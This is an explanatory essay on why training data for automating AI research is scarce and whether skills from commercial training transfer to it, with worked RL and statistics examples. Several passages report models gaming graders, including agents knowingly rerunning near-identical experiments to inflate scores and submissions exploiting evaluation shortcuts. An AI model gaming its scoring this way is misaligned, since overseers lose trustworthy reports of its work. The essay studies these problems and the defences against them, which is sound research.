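# Data scarcity in automating AI research, and whether skills from commercial training transfer to it

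## AI research as work, and how models are trained to do it

AI research is the work of improving AI systems. It includes choosing a question, designing experiments, writing training code and interpreting the results. AI companies want their models to do this work. They usually teach a model a skill by giving it examples to imitate or practice tasks that a computer can score, but both are scarce for AI research. The question is whether a model can learn to do AI research from training on other kinds of work.

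Companies already do a great deal of commercial training, which means training models on work that customers pay for, such as office tasks, customer support and software engineering. Some of the skills this work requires are general ones that research also requires. For example, a model handling a billing complaint over forty messages has to keep track of its goal, notice when an earlier step went wrong and judge which details matter, and a researcher has to do the same over a month of experiments. Researchers still dispute whether practising these skills on commercial work makes a model better at research.

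Much of the interest in the question comes from a feedback loop in which a more capable model can do more AI research, and that research can produce a more capable model. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. The idea is old. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) quotes the computer scientist I. J. Good, who wrote in 1964 of the "intelligence explosion" that would follow the first smarter-than-human machine. Some definitions are stricter than others. The *Technical primer* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reserves the term for full automation with no human intervention, while Fortune (2026) allows a little intervention.

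### What AI researchers do

Nobody has a settled list of the tasks in AI research. Toner and colleagues start from the two overlapping roles that drive the work at most leading AI companies. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing time. Research engineers write the code for an experiment, monitor it for crashes, fix bugs and assemble datasets.

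Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives a much finer breakdown, listing more than sixty tasks in six categories. It is named after the catalogue economists use to describe about 1,000 American jobs. Epoch AI, a research group, split any task whose parts AI might plausibly take over at very different times. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses this scheme to sort the output of the company's own coding agents (models that act through tools such as a command line), and names the categories as decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate.

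A list of six activities, cut slightly differently, is enough to see where training data might come from.

| Activity | Example | What usually reaches the public |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Working on memory for long documents rather than on arithmetic | The question itself, seldom the ones passed over |
| Designing experiments | Picking a model size, a point of comparison and a measure of success | The final design, in a paper's methods section |
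| Writing and debugging code | Implementing a new training method and finding out why it returns infinities | A great deal of finished code, and many questions and answers about bugs |
| Running and monitoring training | Seeing the model's error jump overnight and restarting from an earlier saved copy | Little, apart from a few accounts of whole projects |
| Reading noisy results | Judging whether a gain of half a point is real | Final tables and charts |
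| Deciding what to do next | Dropping a method after two weeks, or giving it a third | Almost nothing |

The right-hand column is mostly a list of products. Papers and code repositories record what a project ended with, but not the work that led to it. In *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a long public account of training a language model, Hugging Face complains that published reports show only what worked. They leave out the late-night debugging, the sudden spikes in error, and bugs like the subtle one Hugging Face had in how its training code split the model across processors. Lewis Tunstall, who leads the company's post-training team, writes in a lecture summary that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper. Secrecy leaves even less on record. According to the software company Arize, the big labs regularly published their methods until around the time of GPT-4,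 then went quiet. Microsoft's 109-page report on its MAI-Thinking-1 model is an exception.

Models have a large written record of code to learn from. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), points out that today's models mastered the Transformer, the design behind most language models, from millions of blog posts, tutorials, forum answers and codebases that put the idea to use, rather than from the paper that introduced it. No such mass of text exists for research taste, the ability to judge, before the results are known, which questions, ideas and experiments are worth pursuing.

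The parts of research that are least recorded also take up the least time. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, a small study from 2024, participants distinguished planning a research direction from planning the details of an experiment. Epoch AI summarized their answers as saying that forming hypotheses and planning are vital but take relatively little of a project's time compared with coding and debugging. Recording researchers at work would therefore fill the gap unevenly, since a thousand hours of screen recordings might include many hundreds of hours of coding but only a few dozen moments when someone changed direction. Logs from AI agents have the same gap. OpenAI found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of its agents' output, and people there still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

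In practice, too, agents can have the engineering skill for research but lack the judgement. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers, giving them six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents finished all of the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Two papers are a very small sample, but the result is a reason not to treat skill at research code as a measure of skill at research.

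Reading results takes judgement. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting point end with different scores, so a small gain may be luck. If someone reruns an unchanged method ten times and the scores follow a bell curve, the best score will average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Keeping only that score will make a useless method look like an improvement. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes two AI models that did much the same thing, repeating near-identical runs after struggling to make progress.

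### Pretraining and demonstrations

A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict very large amounts of text and code one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the token that actually came next. If *p* is 0.25, the loss is about 1.39; if *p* is 0.5, it is about 0.69. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the average loss. The UK government noted in a 2023 discussion paper that prediction on diverse data is enough on its own to produce sophisticated capabilities. Pretraining gives a model the textbook knowledge for AI research and most of its familiarity with code, but it can teach the unrecorded parts of the job only indirectly.

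Learning from demonstrations uses much the same arithmetic on chosen examples. People write or record good responses to a task, and the model learns to predict them. One common form is instruction tuning, which a Belfer Center glossary defines as training on many examples of tasks and correct responses. A demonstration of AI research would have to be longer than a question and an answer. It would include the files the researcher opened, the commands they used, and the run they stopped halfway, with their reason for stopping it. Forethought's essay contrasts a finished spreadsheet model in finance with a step-by-step record of an expert building one, and a published paper is more like the finished spreadsheet.

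### Reinforcement learning, through one small task

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely, so no expert has to supply the steps. Epoch AI's overview of the field describes the parts that make up an environment: a task, a set of actions the model can take (such as running code), and a grader (which may be an automatic test or another model marking against a rubric). One complete attempt is called a rollout, or a trajectory when it is kept as data.

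Take a small research task, with invented numbers. The environment contains a script that trains a tiny language model for ten minutes and reaches a loss of 4.00 on text held back for testing. The instruction is to lower that loss without lengthening the run. The model can read files, edit them and run commands. When it submits, the grader runs the edited script from scratch, measures the loss itself and awards the reduction as the score, with zero for a crash. The model makes four attempts:

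| Rollout | What the model does | Final loss | Score | Score minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Tries three learning rates (sizes of training step) in short runs and keeps the best | 3.70 | 0.30 | +0.10 |
| B | Guesses a much larger learning rate | Crash | 0 | −0.20 |
| C | Looks at the data first, finds a bug that cuts every document short, and fixes it | 3.50 | 0.50 | +0.30 |
| D | Tidies the code and submits it | 4.00 | 0 | −0.20 |

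The average score is 0.20, and the last column gives each attempt's advantage over it, written *A*ᵢ. A simple form of the update is then

change in weights = η × Σᵢ *A*ᵢ × ∇ log *p*(rollout *i*)

Here *p*(rollout *i*) is the probability that the model gave to the tokens it wrote in that attempt, ∇ log *p* is the direction of weight change that makes those tokens more likely, and η is a small step size. The update raises the probability of what the model wrote in C, with three times the weight it gives to A, and lowers the probability of what it wrote in B and D. Training then moves on to another task. Working systems also limit how far one update can move the weights.

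The score applies to the whole attempt, so if the model wasted half of C on an irrelevant file, the update rewards that too. It takes many rollouts to separate the useful steps from the wasted ones. If all four attempts had scored zero, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing, so tasks have to be hard, but not so hard that every attempt fails. The grader also has to be difficult to fool. If it had used the loss that the script printed, a rollout could have beaten all four by editing the print statement. Epoch AI reports that models do game graders, and that preventing it takes extensive iteration.

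The task is a smaller version of those in RE-Bench, a set of seven hand-made environments that the evaluation organisation METR built in 2024 to test models on AI research. Each environment provides a starting solution, processors to run it on and a score. METR acknowledges in its *AI R&D Evaluation Report* that these environments have clearer objectives and shorter feedback loops than real research engineering. This format works well for debugging and tuning but poorly for choosing a research question, since the score might arrive a year later, after many other decisions have affected it.

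### What counts as transfer

Rollout C scored best, but it is unclear what the model learned from it. The model may have learned that this script cuts documents short, or it may have learned to look at the data before tuning anything, which would help with other scripts and possibly with a customer's broken sales report. The update rule does not distinguish between the two, so the only way to tell is to test the model on different tasks.

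Transfer is a change in performance on one kind of task caused by training on another. To measure it, an experimenter takes two copies of a model, trains one on task A, and compares both on task B. A common score is pass@1, the share of tasks a model solves when given one attempt at each. If the untrained copy solves 40% of B and the trained copy solves 46%, transfer is positive, at six percentage points. If the trained copy also solves 40%, there is no transfer. If it solves 37%, transfer is negative, which can happen when training on A weakens an ability required for B. The comparison has to use copies of the same model, because a newer model that does better on both A and B may have improved for other reasons.

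How much a positive result means depends on how different the test tasks are from the training tasks. The smallest step is to a new task of the same kind, such as another training script with a different bug. A new subject is a larger step. A model trained on mathematics problems might be tested on physics problems, where the facts change but the questions still have checkable answers. The largest step is to a new kind of work, where the structure of the job also changes. For example, a support agent can close a ticket once the customer has a refund, but a researcher choosing between two projects has no such clear endpoint and may never learn how the other project would have gone. Commercial training would have to transfer to a new kind of work to produce AI researchers, so gains on a second script or in physics are only weak evidence that it will.

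Forethought's essay distinguishes a learning method, which generalises well, from a trained network, which generalises badly. AlphaZero, a single learning algorithm, mastered both chess and Go by training on each, but a network trained on chess does poorly at Go. Transfer in the sense used here concerns the trained network. The success of RL in many fields is therefore weak evidence that a model trained by RL in one field will improve in another.

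### Quantity, quality and coverage

"Not enough data" can mean three different things, and Davidson's Forethought essay separates them, crediting Herbie Bradley with the breakdown.

A shortage of quantity means the company needs more of the data it already has. It may have two hundred useful tasks like the loss-lowering exercise and need twenty thousand. A shortage of quality means the data trains the right skill at too low a level. The company may have recordings of students tuning small models but want recordings of its best researchers, or it may have debugging tasks that its models now solve every time and need harder ones. A shortage of coverage means the data leaves out a skill entirely. The company might have a million debugging sessions but no record of a researcher deciding, three weeks into a project, that it is based on a mistake.

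More debugging sessions would not help with that last gap, however good they were. Davidson considers it the most important gap for AI research, and finds that coding data is abundant while data showing good research taste is much scarcer. He argues that if what models learn in RL continues to generalise poorly, companies may have to construct data for most parts of the research workflow, by recording researchers' screens or by building environments for one part of the job after another, which is expensive. If skills transferred well, companies could leave some of those parts out. Davidson expects them to train models for AI research on a mixture of specialised research data, related subjects such as mathematics, cybersecurity and software engineering, and exercises in general skills such as problem solving and staying coherent over long tasks. Only the specialised data covers the job directly,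 and the rest helps to the extent that it transfers.

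## Why training data for AI research is hard to produce

If companies could make enough specialised data, they would have little need for skills to transfer from other kinds of work. Several obstacles make this difficult, and some are easier to overcome with money than others.

### Know-how that nobody has written down

Published papers leave out failed runs and abandoned plans, but a company can recover many of these from its own files. What its researchers never put into words is harder to recover. An experienced researcher may suspect a bad batch of data from a loss curve without being able to explain why. Transformer's article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* lists skills that people learn only through experience, including research taste, coordinating dozens of research projects and running very large computing clusters. Some of the missing knowledge depends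 on studies that nobody has run yet, so no recording of an expert could contain it.

Recording experts is also slow. In the article, Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, discussed an extreme example in which every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, narrated the job aloud and helped the model when it had problems. He suspects that companies would need months of such data to begin with, that the first round would fail, and that learning to use this new kind of data would take longer still. This is a guess, and chipmaking is a hard case because so much of it is physical. AI research happens on computers, which can log every command and file edit directly.

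AI companies have another advantage, Davidson points out in a Forethought essay. When a model does badly at some part of AI research, the company can study the failure closely because the work is done in-house. Staff can then write a demonstration of the right approach or build an environment that targets the weakness, with models doing much of the drafting. Companies seldom see commercial work this clearly because, Davidson notes, they win business customers by promising never to train on their data.

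A log of a model's work helps only if someone can tell what went wrong. A crashed script leaves an error message, but if a model abandons a good project too early, the log contains no sign that the project was good.

### Experts' time

Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds RL environments for several leading AI companies, and told Transformer that the supply of human expertise heavily limits this work. One of the company's projects trains models to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads. The tasks have to come from people skilled at attacking AI systems, and only a limited number of good ones are available to hire. Recordings of experts at work are probably too unstructured for current training methods, though McIntyre thinks this could change. For now, McIntyre warned, "if you try to do it too quickly, you'll just produce slop."

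A company that sells expert-built environments has a commercial reason to say they are hard to produce, but *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes similar difficulties at Scale AI, a data company that assembled AI research tasks for testing models. About 60 researchers contributed, and 45 tasks have survived so far from hundreds of proposals. Each task had to pass eight checks. Scale reruns the task's starting solution to measure how much its score varies by chance. It also has agents try to break the grader instead of solving the task, and treats every successful exploit as a defect to fix. Four leading agents then try the task three times each under its full budget, and two of Scale's own researchers review the result. A task that changes after review goes through all the checks again.

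If every 60 contributors produced 45 tasks, a training set of 1,700 tasks would take about 2,300 people. Full-time builders would each produce more, and training tasks can probably be rougher than test tasks, so the number needed is likely much lower, though still large for a small profession.

Tasks require less expert time when they are built from something experts have already made. Forethought gives the example of Mechanize, a startup that builds difficult environments out of real software systems. If the task is to rebuild an existing program, the original already shows what a good answer looks like, and a grader can compare the copy with it. AI research has some targets of this kind, such as a published training method with a known score, but it has none for choosing between two projects.

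The leading AI companies also employ many of the people best placed to write research tasks. Transformer gives this as one reason for optimism, since a company automating its own research already has experts on staff, which it would not if it were automating law. However, those researchers are expensive, and building environments takes time away from their own experiments.

### What the attempts cost

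RL needs many attempts at every task, and most attempts at AI research involve training or running other models. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) of Surge AI, another data company, trained a model on 1,700 coding tasks with 8 rollouts each, or 13,600 in total. This is a realistic size for a modest training run. Suppose a company ran the same number of rollouts on research tasks.

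The cost depends on how much computing each attempt may use, usually measured in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one hour on one of the chips that train AI models. Yi and Gosai allow up to 12 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100 chip. Owen and Bye gave each of their agents 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a single training technique. OpenRSI, a research community drafting tasks closer to industrial scale, lists a pretraining task that takes 18,432 H100-hours per run. An H100 rented for $2.95 an hour on 28 November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

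| Budget per rollout | GPU-hours for 13,600 rollouts | Cost at $2.95 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 12 GPU-hours | 163,200 | $0.48 million |
| 3,000 GPU-hours | 40.8 million | $120 million |
| 18,432 GPU-hours | 251 million | $740 million |

The rental price is uncertain. In mid-October, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported $2.74 an hour for completed rentals and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones. At those prices, the 3,000-hour version would cost between $112 million and $144 million. Large companies use many chips of their own, so for them the cost is closer to the value of the other work those chips could have done.

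The example assumes that every rollout uses its full budget, and many would not. In *RSI Arena* (2026), an experiment that gave each of ten agents 144 hours to improve the same model, one agent stopped after 12 hours and 19 GPU-hours. *RSI Arena* also found that use of the budget did not predict results. The table, however, leaves out the costs of running the agent and of grading, and grading can cost more than the attempt. In *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent has 4 hours on one of Nvidia's newer B300 chips to rewrite a training algorithm, and the grader then reruns the new code from scratch for up to 12 hours. At the B300's late-November rent of $10.85 an hour, one attempt would cost up to $43 and its grading up to $130.

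A company that spends tens of billions of dollars on computing could afford $120 million. But it might have to pay more than once, because 1,700 tasks is a small training set and each new model may need its own training.

Money does less to shorten the wait for results. RL proceeds in rounds, and each round starts with the model the previous round produced. Mehta and colleagues ran 108 rounds, which would take 54 days if each had to wait for a 12-hour research attempt. With six-day attempts, like those in *RSI Arena*, they would take 648 days, by which time the company would probably have replaced the model it was training. Engineers can reduce the wait by using fewer, larger rounds or by starting new attempts before the slowest old ones finish, but each update then fits the current model somewhat less well.

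### Noise, and results that come late

The final score may be partly luck, because losses vary with a run's random starting point, or seed. An experiment by Prime Intellect, an AI company whose agents tried to speed up the training of a language model, showed that the loss also varies, though much less, when the same recipe runs again on the same seed. This happens because GPUs do not carry out their arithmetic in exactly the same way each time.

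A little statistics shows how quickly noise raises the bill. Suppose that losses vary between seeds with a standard deviation σ, and that a new method truly lowers the loss by *d*. An experimenter runs the old and the new method *n* times each and compares the averages. The difference between the averages has a standard error of σ√(2/*n*). For the gain to be twice the standard error, a common if lenient standard, the experimenter needs

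*n* = 8(σ/*d*)²

Testing whether one small idea works takes 8 runs of each method if the gain is as large as the noise, and 32 of each if it is half as large. In the second case, the 64 runs take about eleven hours on one machine for a ten-minute script, or 768 GPU-hours if each run uses 12 GPU-hours.

Careful design can recover some of this. In Prime Intellect's experiment, agents in 42 of about 100 runs discovered the smaller kind of noise through testing, without a hint from the instructions. An agent that knows about it can compare two recipes on the same seed, which cancels much of the luck and lets the agent detect smaller differences for the same money. A training set for AI research ought to teach this sort of practical knowledge.

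A repeatable result can also mislead, because some methods help only small models and others help only large ones. Researchers therefore test methods at several model sizes. OpenRSI's pretraining task uses its 18,432 GPU-hours to do this with models ranging from 550 million weights to about 2.5 billion, which is still small by commercial standards. A grader that tests only the smallest models will reward methods that work at that size, even if they don't help larger models.

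Because of such scale-dependent advances, Davidson supposes that algorithmic progress might run at half speed if companies could not increase their training compute. Davidson classes this as a shortage of computing power, not data, but the two are hard to separate for someone building an environment, because scoring such an idea reliably requires a large training run.

For many research decisions, the final result comes too late to use, so environments use a substitute that is available sooner. Benchmark scores are a common one. In *RSI Arena*, the organisers used 20 benchmarks to score models that agents had trained, then let people rate the models. Benchmark progress and human ratings had a correlation of 0.73, so the benchmarks account for only about half of the variation in what people preferred (0.73² ≈ 0.53). A model trained on the benchmark scores alone would learn to produce some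 successors that score well but please users less.

### Graders that models can fool

People who are optimistic about data usually point to code and mathematics, where checking an answer is easier than finding it. A company can have a model write many problems, keep only those whose answers check out, and train the next model on them. Transformer reports that this already seems to fill gaps in both subjects fairly well. AI research is partly code, so it gets part of the benefit. For example, a test can show that a data loader works or that a training script runs twice as fast.

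A score is a less reliable training signal when it is only a proxy for the research goal. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined what agents submit when asked to improve an AI system. It kept the best of each model's three solutions to each task, which left 252. Most combined established techniques. Sixteen (6.3%) exploited a shortcut in the evaluation, and only three (1.2%) counted as new approaches after a manual review. Keeping the best of three may overstate the rate of cheating, because exploits tend to score well, but an RL update also favors the highest-scoring solutions. If the same proportions held during training, it would include about five successful exploits for every new approach.

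Models sometimes exploit graders deliberately. Owen and Bye read the transcripts of the two models that kept rerunning near-identical experiments and found that both had recognised the reruns would falsely inflate their scores. One described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

Environment builders have some standard defences. On RSI Bench, agents never see the final test, nothing but their submission goes into the clean grading environment, and a model checks every trial transcript for broken rules while a task is under review. Each defence takes more time and computing. Scoring rules that are harmless in a benchmark can also create bad incentives in training. RSI Bench gives a negative score to a submission that does worse than the starting solution, and zero to an invalid one. A model trained on those scores could learn to make its own submission invalid when it would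 probably score below zero.

Models could do some of the work of building graders, but they still make mistakes that would matter. *EvalResearchBench* (2026) has agents design a cheap evaluation to stand in for expensive benchmarks, testing and revising tasks and graders before settling on a final version. The agents fixed faults as they worked, but some of their finished evaluations still cut answers short, ran out of budget or let a few questions dominate the score. A sample of public tasks chosen by people was also hard to beat. The evaluation that worked best on the targets the agents could see was not the best on the hidden ones, so a company could not rely on development results alone to pick the best design.

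### Why hard tasks teach little

Training on a hard task can waste most of its compute even when the grader is accurate and noiseless, because the model learns nothing when every rollout gets the same score. A short calculation shows how often that happens.

Suppose that the grader only passes or fails an attempt, and that each rollout passes with chance *q*, independently of the others. All *G* rollouts pass with probability *q*ᴳ, and all fail with probability (1 − *q*)ᴳ. The two outcomes cannot happen together, so the chance that every rollout scores alike is

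*q*ᴳ + (1 − *q*)ᴳ

With 8 rollouts per task, as Mehta and colleagues used, the formula gives these values:

| Chance that one rollout passes | Chance that all 8 score alike |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 5% | 66% |
| 1% | 92% |

In the 3,000-hour example, if the pass rate were 5%, about $80 million of the $120 million would go to rollouts that had no effect on the model. More rollouts per task would help, but slowly: it takes 14 per task at a 5% pass rate, and 69 at a 1% pass rate, to bring the chance of a wasted group below half. A company could drop its hardest tasks instead, but the model has the most left to learn from those.

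Partial credit is a better remedy. Mehta and colleagues split each task into separate checks and score a rollout by the share it passes, so passing 3 of 12 earns 0.25. Eight failed attempts can then earn different scores, and the update favours those that passed the most checks.

Under simple partial credit, a model can gain credit on new requirements by breaking something that used to work. Suppose a request to add a feature has 12 checks, and the quickest way to satisfy 10 of them disables the login page. The model would still score 0.83. Mehta and colleagues therefore added a gate that tests the software's existing behaviour and sets the whole score to zero if any test fails. A rollout that meets all 12 new requirements but breaks one of 100 old tests scores zero, so the model gains nothing from that trade-off.

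Research tasks suit partial credit because measures such as loss and accuracy vary by degree. Yi and Gosai score an agent by the share of the gap it closes between the starting solution and a perfect result. On one of their tasks, the starting solution solves 11% of problems, so an agent that reaches 74% has closed 63 of the 89 missing percentage points, or 71% of the gap.

A score such as final loss almost never comes out the same for two rollouts, so a group of rollouts almost always gives a training signal, but that signal can be noise. For example, eight attempts that changed nothing useful might have final losses scattered between 3.998 and 4.002 by chance. Training systems like that of Mehta and colleagues divide each rollout's advantage by the spread of scores in its group, which makes these tiny differences count as much as a real fall in loss from 4.0 to 3.5. The update then pushes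 the model towards whatever the luckiest attempt did. Over many tasks these pushes tend to cancel out, but this requires more rollouts. A builder can also round off differences smaller than the noise, but only if someone has first measured it, as Scale does by rerunning its starting solutions.

### New techniques and the paradigm tax

Davidson argues that if companies overcome these problems and train models that match people at today's AI research, their success would create a new shortage of data. If the models then invent something as important as the Transformer, there won't yet be a large body of human writing about it, like the one that taught them the old techniques, so they may understand it less well than the technique it replaced. Davidson calls this a "paradigm tax".

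The argument depends on models being poor at learning from few examples, an ability called sample efficiency. A human researcher can read one good paper, try the method for a week and begin to use it well. If models could do the same, a single write-up of each discovery would be enough training data. Davidson expects models to still be weak at this when they first match human researchers overall, because their greater speed, numbers and knowledge will compensate. A model might therefore reach human level on existing techniques, speed up research for a while, and then fall below human level on the new techniques it had created.

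There is some evidence of this weakness. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a test in which models play a complicated board game, and the results suggest that they struggle to learn from experience. In a test closer to AI research, Owen and Bye gave their task to newer models whose pretraining data probably included the paper with the answer, but the models still fell short of the paper's result. This fits Davidson's view that models learn a technique poorly from a single document, although these models may have failed for ordinary engineering reasons.

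To teach models a new technique, companies could have them write millions of worked examples of it, or improve how models learn from material in their prompts without further training. Either would take work and computing that current research does not need. Companies could avoid this tax by staying with familiar methods, but they would then pass over some better ones. Old training environments would also lose value as new programming languages and ways of organising research made them out of date. Davidson thinks the tax would slow progress without stopping it, and would disappear once training methods no longer depended on a large human record.

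The same reasoning applies on a smaller scale today. When a company develops a training method and keeps it secret, there are no outside tutorials or forum answers about it, so the company's next model can learn about the method only from whatever internal material the company trains it on.

### Data better than the best human work

Davidson's other long-term problem is data quality. Until now, companies have mostly improved their data by bringing it closer to the best human work, filtering out poor text and paying for better demonstrations. OpenAI has reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models as examples, and data companies such as Scale have moved from crowds of casual workers to qualified specialists. The environments that Mechanize builds also draw on human skill, which is already present in the software. Davidson calls the limit of this approach the "human-quality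 ceiling". Companies or their models have to create any data above that ceiling from scratch, because there is none left to collect.

One method is to let a model think for a long time about a problem, then train it to reach the same answer quickly. Another is to set tasks that nobody has solved, with graders that can recognise a good solution. Davidson does not think either will fail at the limit of human ability, because setting a hard problem and checking an answer are often easier than solving it. People already build environments in which models learn to outperform any person. For example, whoever writes the loss-lowering exercise does not need to know how low the loss can go.

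Only some research has a score like that. To demonstrate better-than-human judgement about which project to start, someone would have to know that a decision was better than the one the best researchers would have made.

In a small trial in *RSIBench-Data* (2026), an agent running on Kimi K2.6 designed training examples to improve a copy of the same model, while a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, produced the attempts. Scores improved over seven tries but never reached the 33% that Kimi K2.6 scored on 100 coding tasks without any of this training. The agent eventually tested whether training itself was lowering the scores by training a version on one 39-token example for a single step, which left the model almost unchanged. That version scored 22%, and the agent selected it.

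A nearly unchanged model should have scored about 33%. Part of the shortfall must come from chance or from the way the set-up handled trained versions, so the trial is weaker evidence about the quality of the data than it first appears. It was also a single run, which cost about $740. Still, the model failed at a job that researchers at AI companies do routinely, on a task with a clear score and quick feedback.

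Davidson expects the ceiling to slow progress rather than halt it, and gives a reason the effect may be small. In many areas, data has been approaching the best human level for some time, and Davidson finds it plausible that progress there has not slowed. If so, going beyond that level may be less difficult than the argument suggests.

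## The arguments over whether general skills carry over

Companies already pay for commercial training, so any benefit it has for AI research costs them almost nothing extra. Some benefit is close to certain, because commercial training often includes software engineering and much of AI research is writing code. The disputed hypothesis is that commercial training improves a model's performance on AI research tasks by more than the shared coding knowledge explains.

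An experiment could disprove the hypothesis that commercial training teaches general skills that carry over to AI research. Suppose researchers train one copy of a model on commercial tasks and another on short coding exercises, stopping when the two do equally well on a separate coding test. Both copies then attempt the same AI-research tasks. In an invented example, the original model solves 20% of these tasks, the coding copy 26% and the commercial copy 31%. Coding knowledge explains six points of the commercial copy's gain, and the remaining five are evidence of general skills. If both copies had scored 26%, the hypothesis would be false for that model and that training set.

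The comparison is less reliable if the coding test misses some programming skills. For example, if commercial training taught the model to find its way around a large codebase, but the test covers only short programs, that knowledge would look like a general skill. Using commercial tasks that involve no programming reduces the problem.

### What the general skills are

"General skills" is too vague to test as a single thing, but *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, Surge AI, 2026) offers a usable breakdown. It describes a long task as a loop in which the agent forms a goal, acts, updates its picture of the situation and checks that picture against the goal. A large goal breaks down into smaller ones, each with its own loop. The paper names four abilities that keep these loops on track: forming the right immediate goal, gathering and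 combining the relevant facts, holding on to the larger goal while working on details, and verifying the result.

Their running example is an agent that reviews a company's software subscriptions and recommends which to renew, renegotiate or cancel. The table puts fact-gathering under planning and adds choosing among options under uncertainty, a skill not on their list. The first four office failures are theirs, and the other entries are invented.

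| Skill | Failure in the subscription review | Comparable failure in AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Forming the right goal | Converts every contract to a monthly cost, and misses the one that renews automatically next week | Raises a benchmark score when the question was why the model fails on long documents |
| Planning, including gathering facts | Counts only human logins, so a tool used mostly by automated accounts looks idle | Starts a week of runs with no run of the old method to compare them with |
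| Keeping to the goal | Cancels a cheap tool to meet the budget, and breaks another tool that depends on it | Shrinks the model to fix a memory error, when the question was about large models |
| Checking results | Trusts a spending list that omits subscriptions paid for on individual cards | Reports a gain that came from test questions in the training data |
| Choosing under uncertainty | Moves to a cheaper supplier with no track record | Drops a good method after two unlucky runs |

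Researchers can test these skills separately by building tasks that each depend heavily on one of them. To test whether a model checks its results, they could plant a bug that makes the first result look better than it is and count how often the model catches it. To test whether a model keeps to its goal, they could introduce an obstacle halfway through and see whether it still works toward the original requirements. Goal formation is easy to score before the model does any work, by having it state its first target.

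Choosing under uncertainty is probably the skill that commercial training exercises least. In each of Ritchie and colleagues' office tasks, for instance, a program checks the final state of the files and services against fixed criteria. Writing those criteria required knowing what a good outcome looked like, and nobody knows that in advance when choosing between two research projects.

### Reasons to expect transfer

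Office projects and research projects have a similar structure. Ritchie and colleagues designed their office tasks to include four difficulties: goals that split into many subtasks, evidence scattered across several places, requirements that conflict, and long chains of steps in which an early mistake spoils everything after it. When they mapped one successful attempt, they counted 53 goals, nested up to ten levels deep. A research project that compares two training methods has the same difficulties. The evidence is in logs, code and old results, the budget limits the number of runs, and a mistake in preparing the data invalidates every later measurement.

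Ritchie and colleagues also suggest why varied training might favour general skills over tricks. A shortcut that works with one spreadsheet library helps on only a few tasks in a large collection, while getting better at relating actions to goals helps on most of them, so RL should reinforce the general improvement more often. They offer this as a hypothesis for why a model trained on office work got better at programming.

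The argument has a gap, because two jobs can involve the same task but require different skills. Accountants and AI researchers both have to check their results, but an accountant needs to know what a plausible sales total is, while a researcher needs to know what a healthy loss curve looks like. A model could learn from accounting to check its work and still not know what to look for in a training run.

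Pretraining partly makes up for the shortage of AI research data. It already includes a great deal of text about loss curves, and commercial training might teach a model to use that knowledge at the right moment. If transfer works this way, it should be strongest for skills like debugging, where people have written down the relevant knowledge, and weakest for research taste.

The training mixture Davidson expects assumes some transfer. In the Forethought essay, Davidson counts computer use among the general skills but does not mention office work, which would be a natural way to practise it. The mixture also keeps specialised research data, so general skills would supplement that data. On present evidence, Davidson thinks generalisation from RL is still "fairly limited".

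In his essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, writes that AI companies are betting that models will acquire general problem-solving skills if trained on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments. These skills would include making progress on an open-ended task for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. Supporters of this view cite the history of language processing, where problems that looked fundamental were solved once models were large enough.

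Patel calls the bet an open empirical question and doubts that it will fully succeed. But he credits this kind of training with producing agents that can orient themselves in an unfamiliar problem, try different strategies and keep going after a setback. This is a large concession from a sceptic, since those are general skills, but it leaves open how widely they apply.

### Reasons to doubt it

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that models get good at what they have the chance to practise. Their abilities are uneven, whereas they would improve fairly evenly if training built up a single general intelligence. Reed's example is a system that outscores Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but cannot practise law and loses at tic-tac-toe. Such examples go out of date quickly, but the unevenness has lasted through several generations of models.

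Reed also contrasts how companies improve their models now with how they did so in earlier years, when a larger model brought many new abilities at once. By Mechanize's own account, one engineer spends about a week building each environment to fix a single failure observed in a leading model. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* similarly observes that AI researchers solve the domains they focus on, "not really by accident", and that generalisation sometimes happens but is messy to track.

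Patel (2025) draws the same inference from what companies buy. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel finds it odd to expect human-like learners soon while supporting a method that builds in skills through checkable tasks, which such learners would make pointless. A later essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI*, shows how specific the purchases are, with data companies advertising for people to convert old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic securities filings and consultants to write template market research. Patel estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, and that the result is a patchwork with "a billion grafts".

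This spending is good evidence that transfer is incomplete, but it does not show that transfer is absent. Suppose an accounting environment raises a model's accounting score by ten points and its score in each of nine other fields by one point. A company that wants at least ten points in every field will still buy nine more environments. An outside observer would see the company adding skills one at a time, even though each purchase raised the model's scores in all ten fields.

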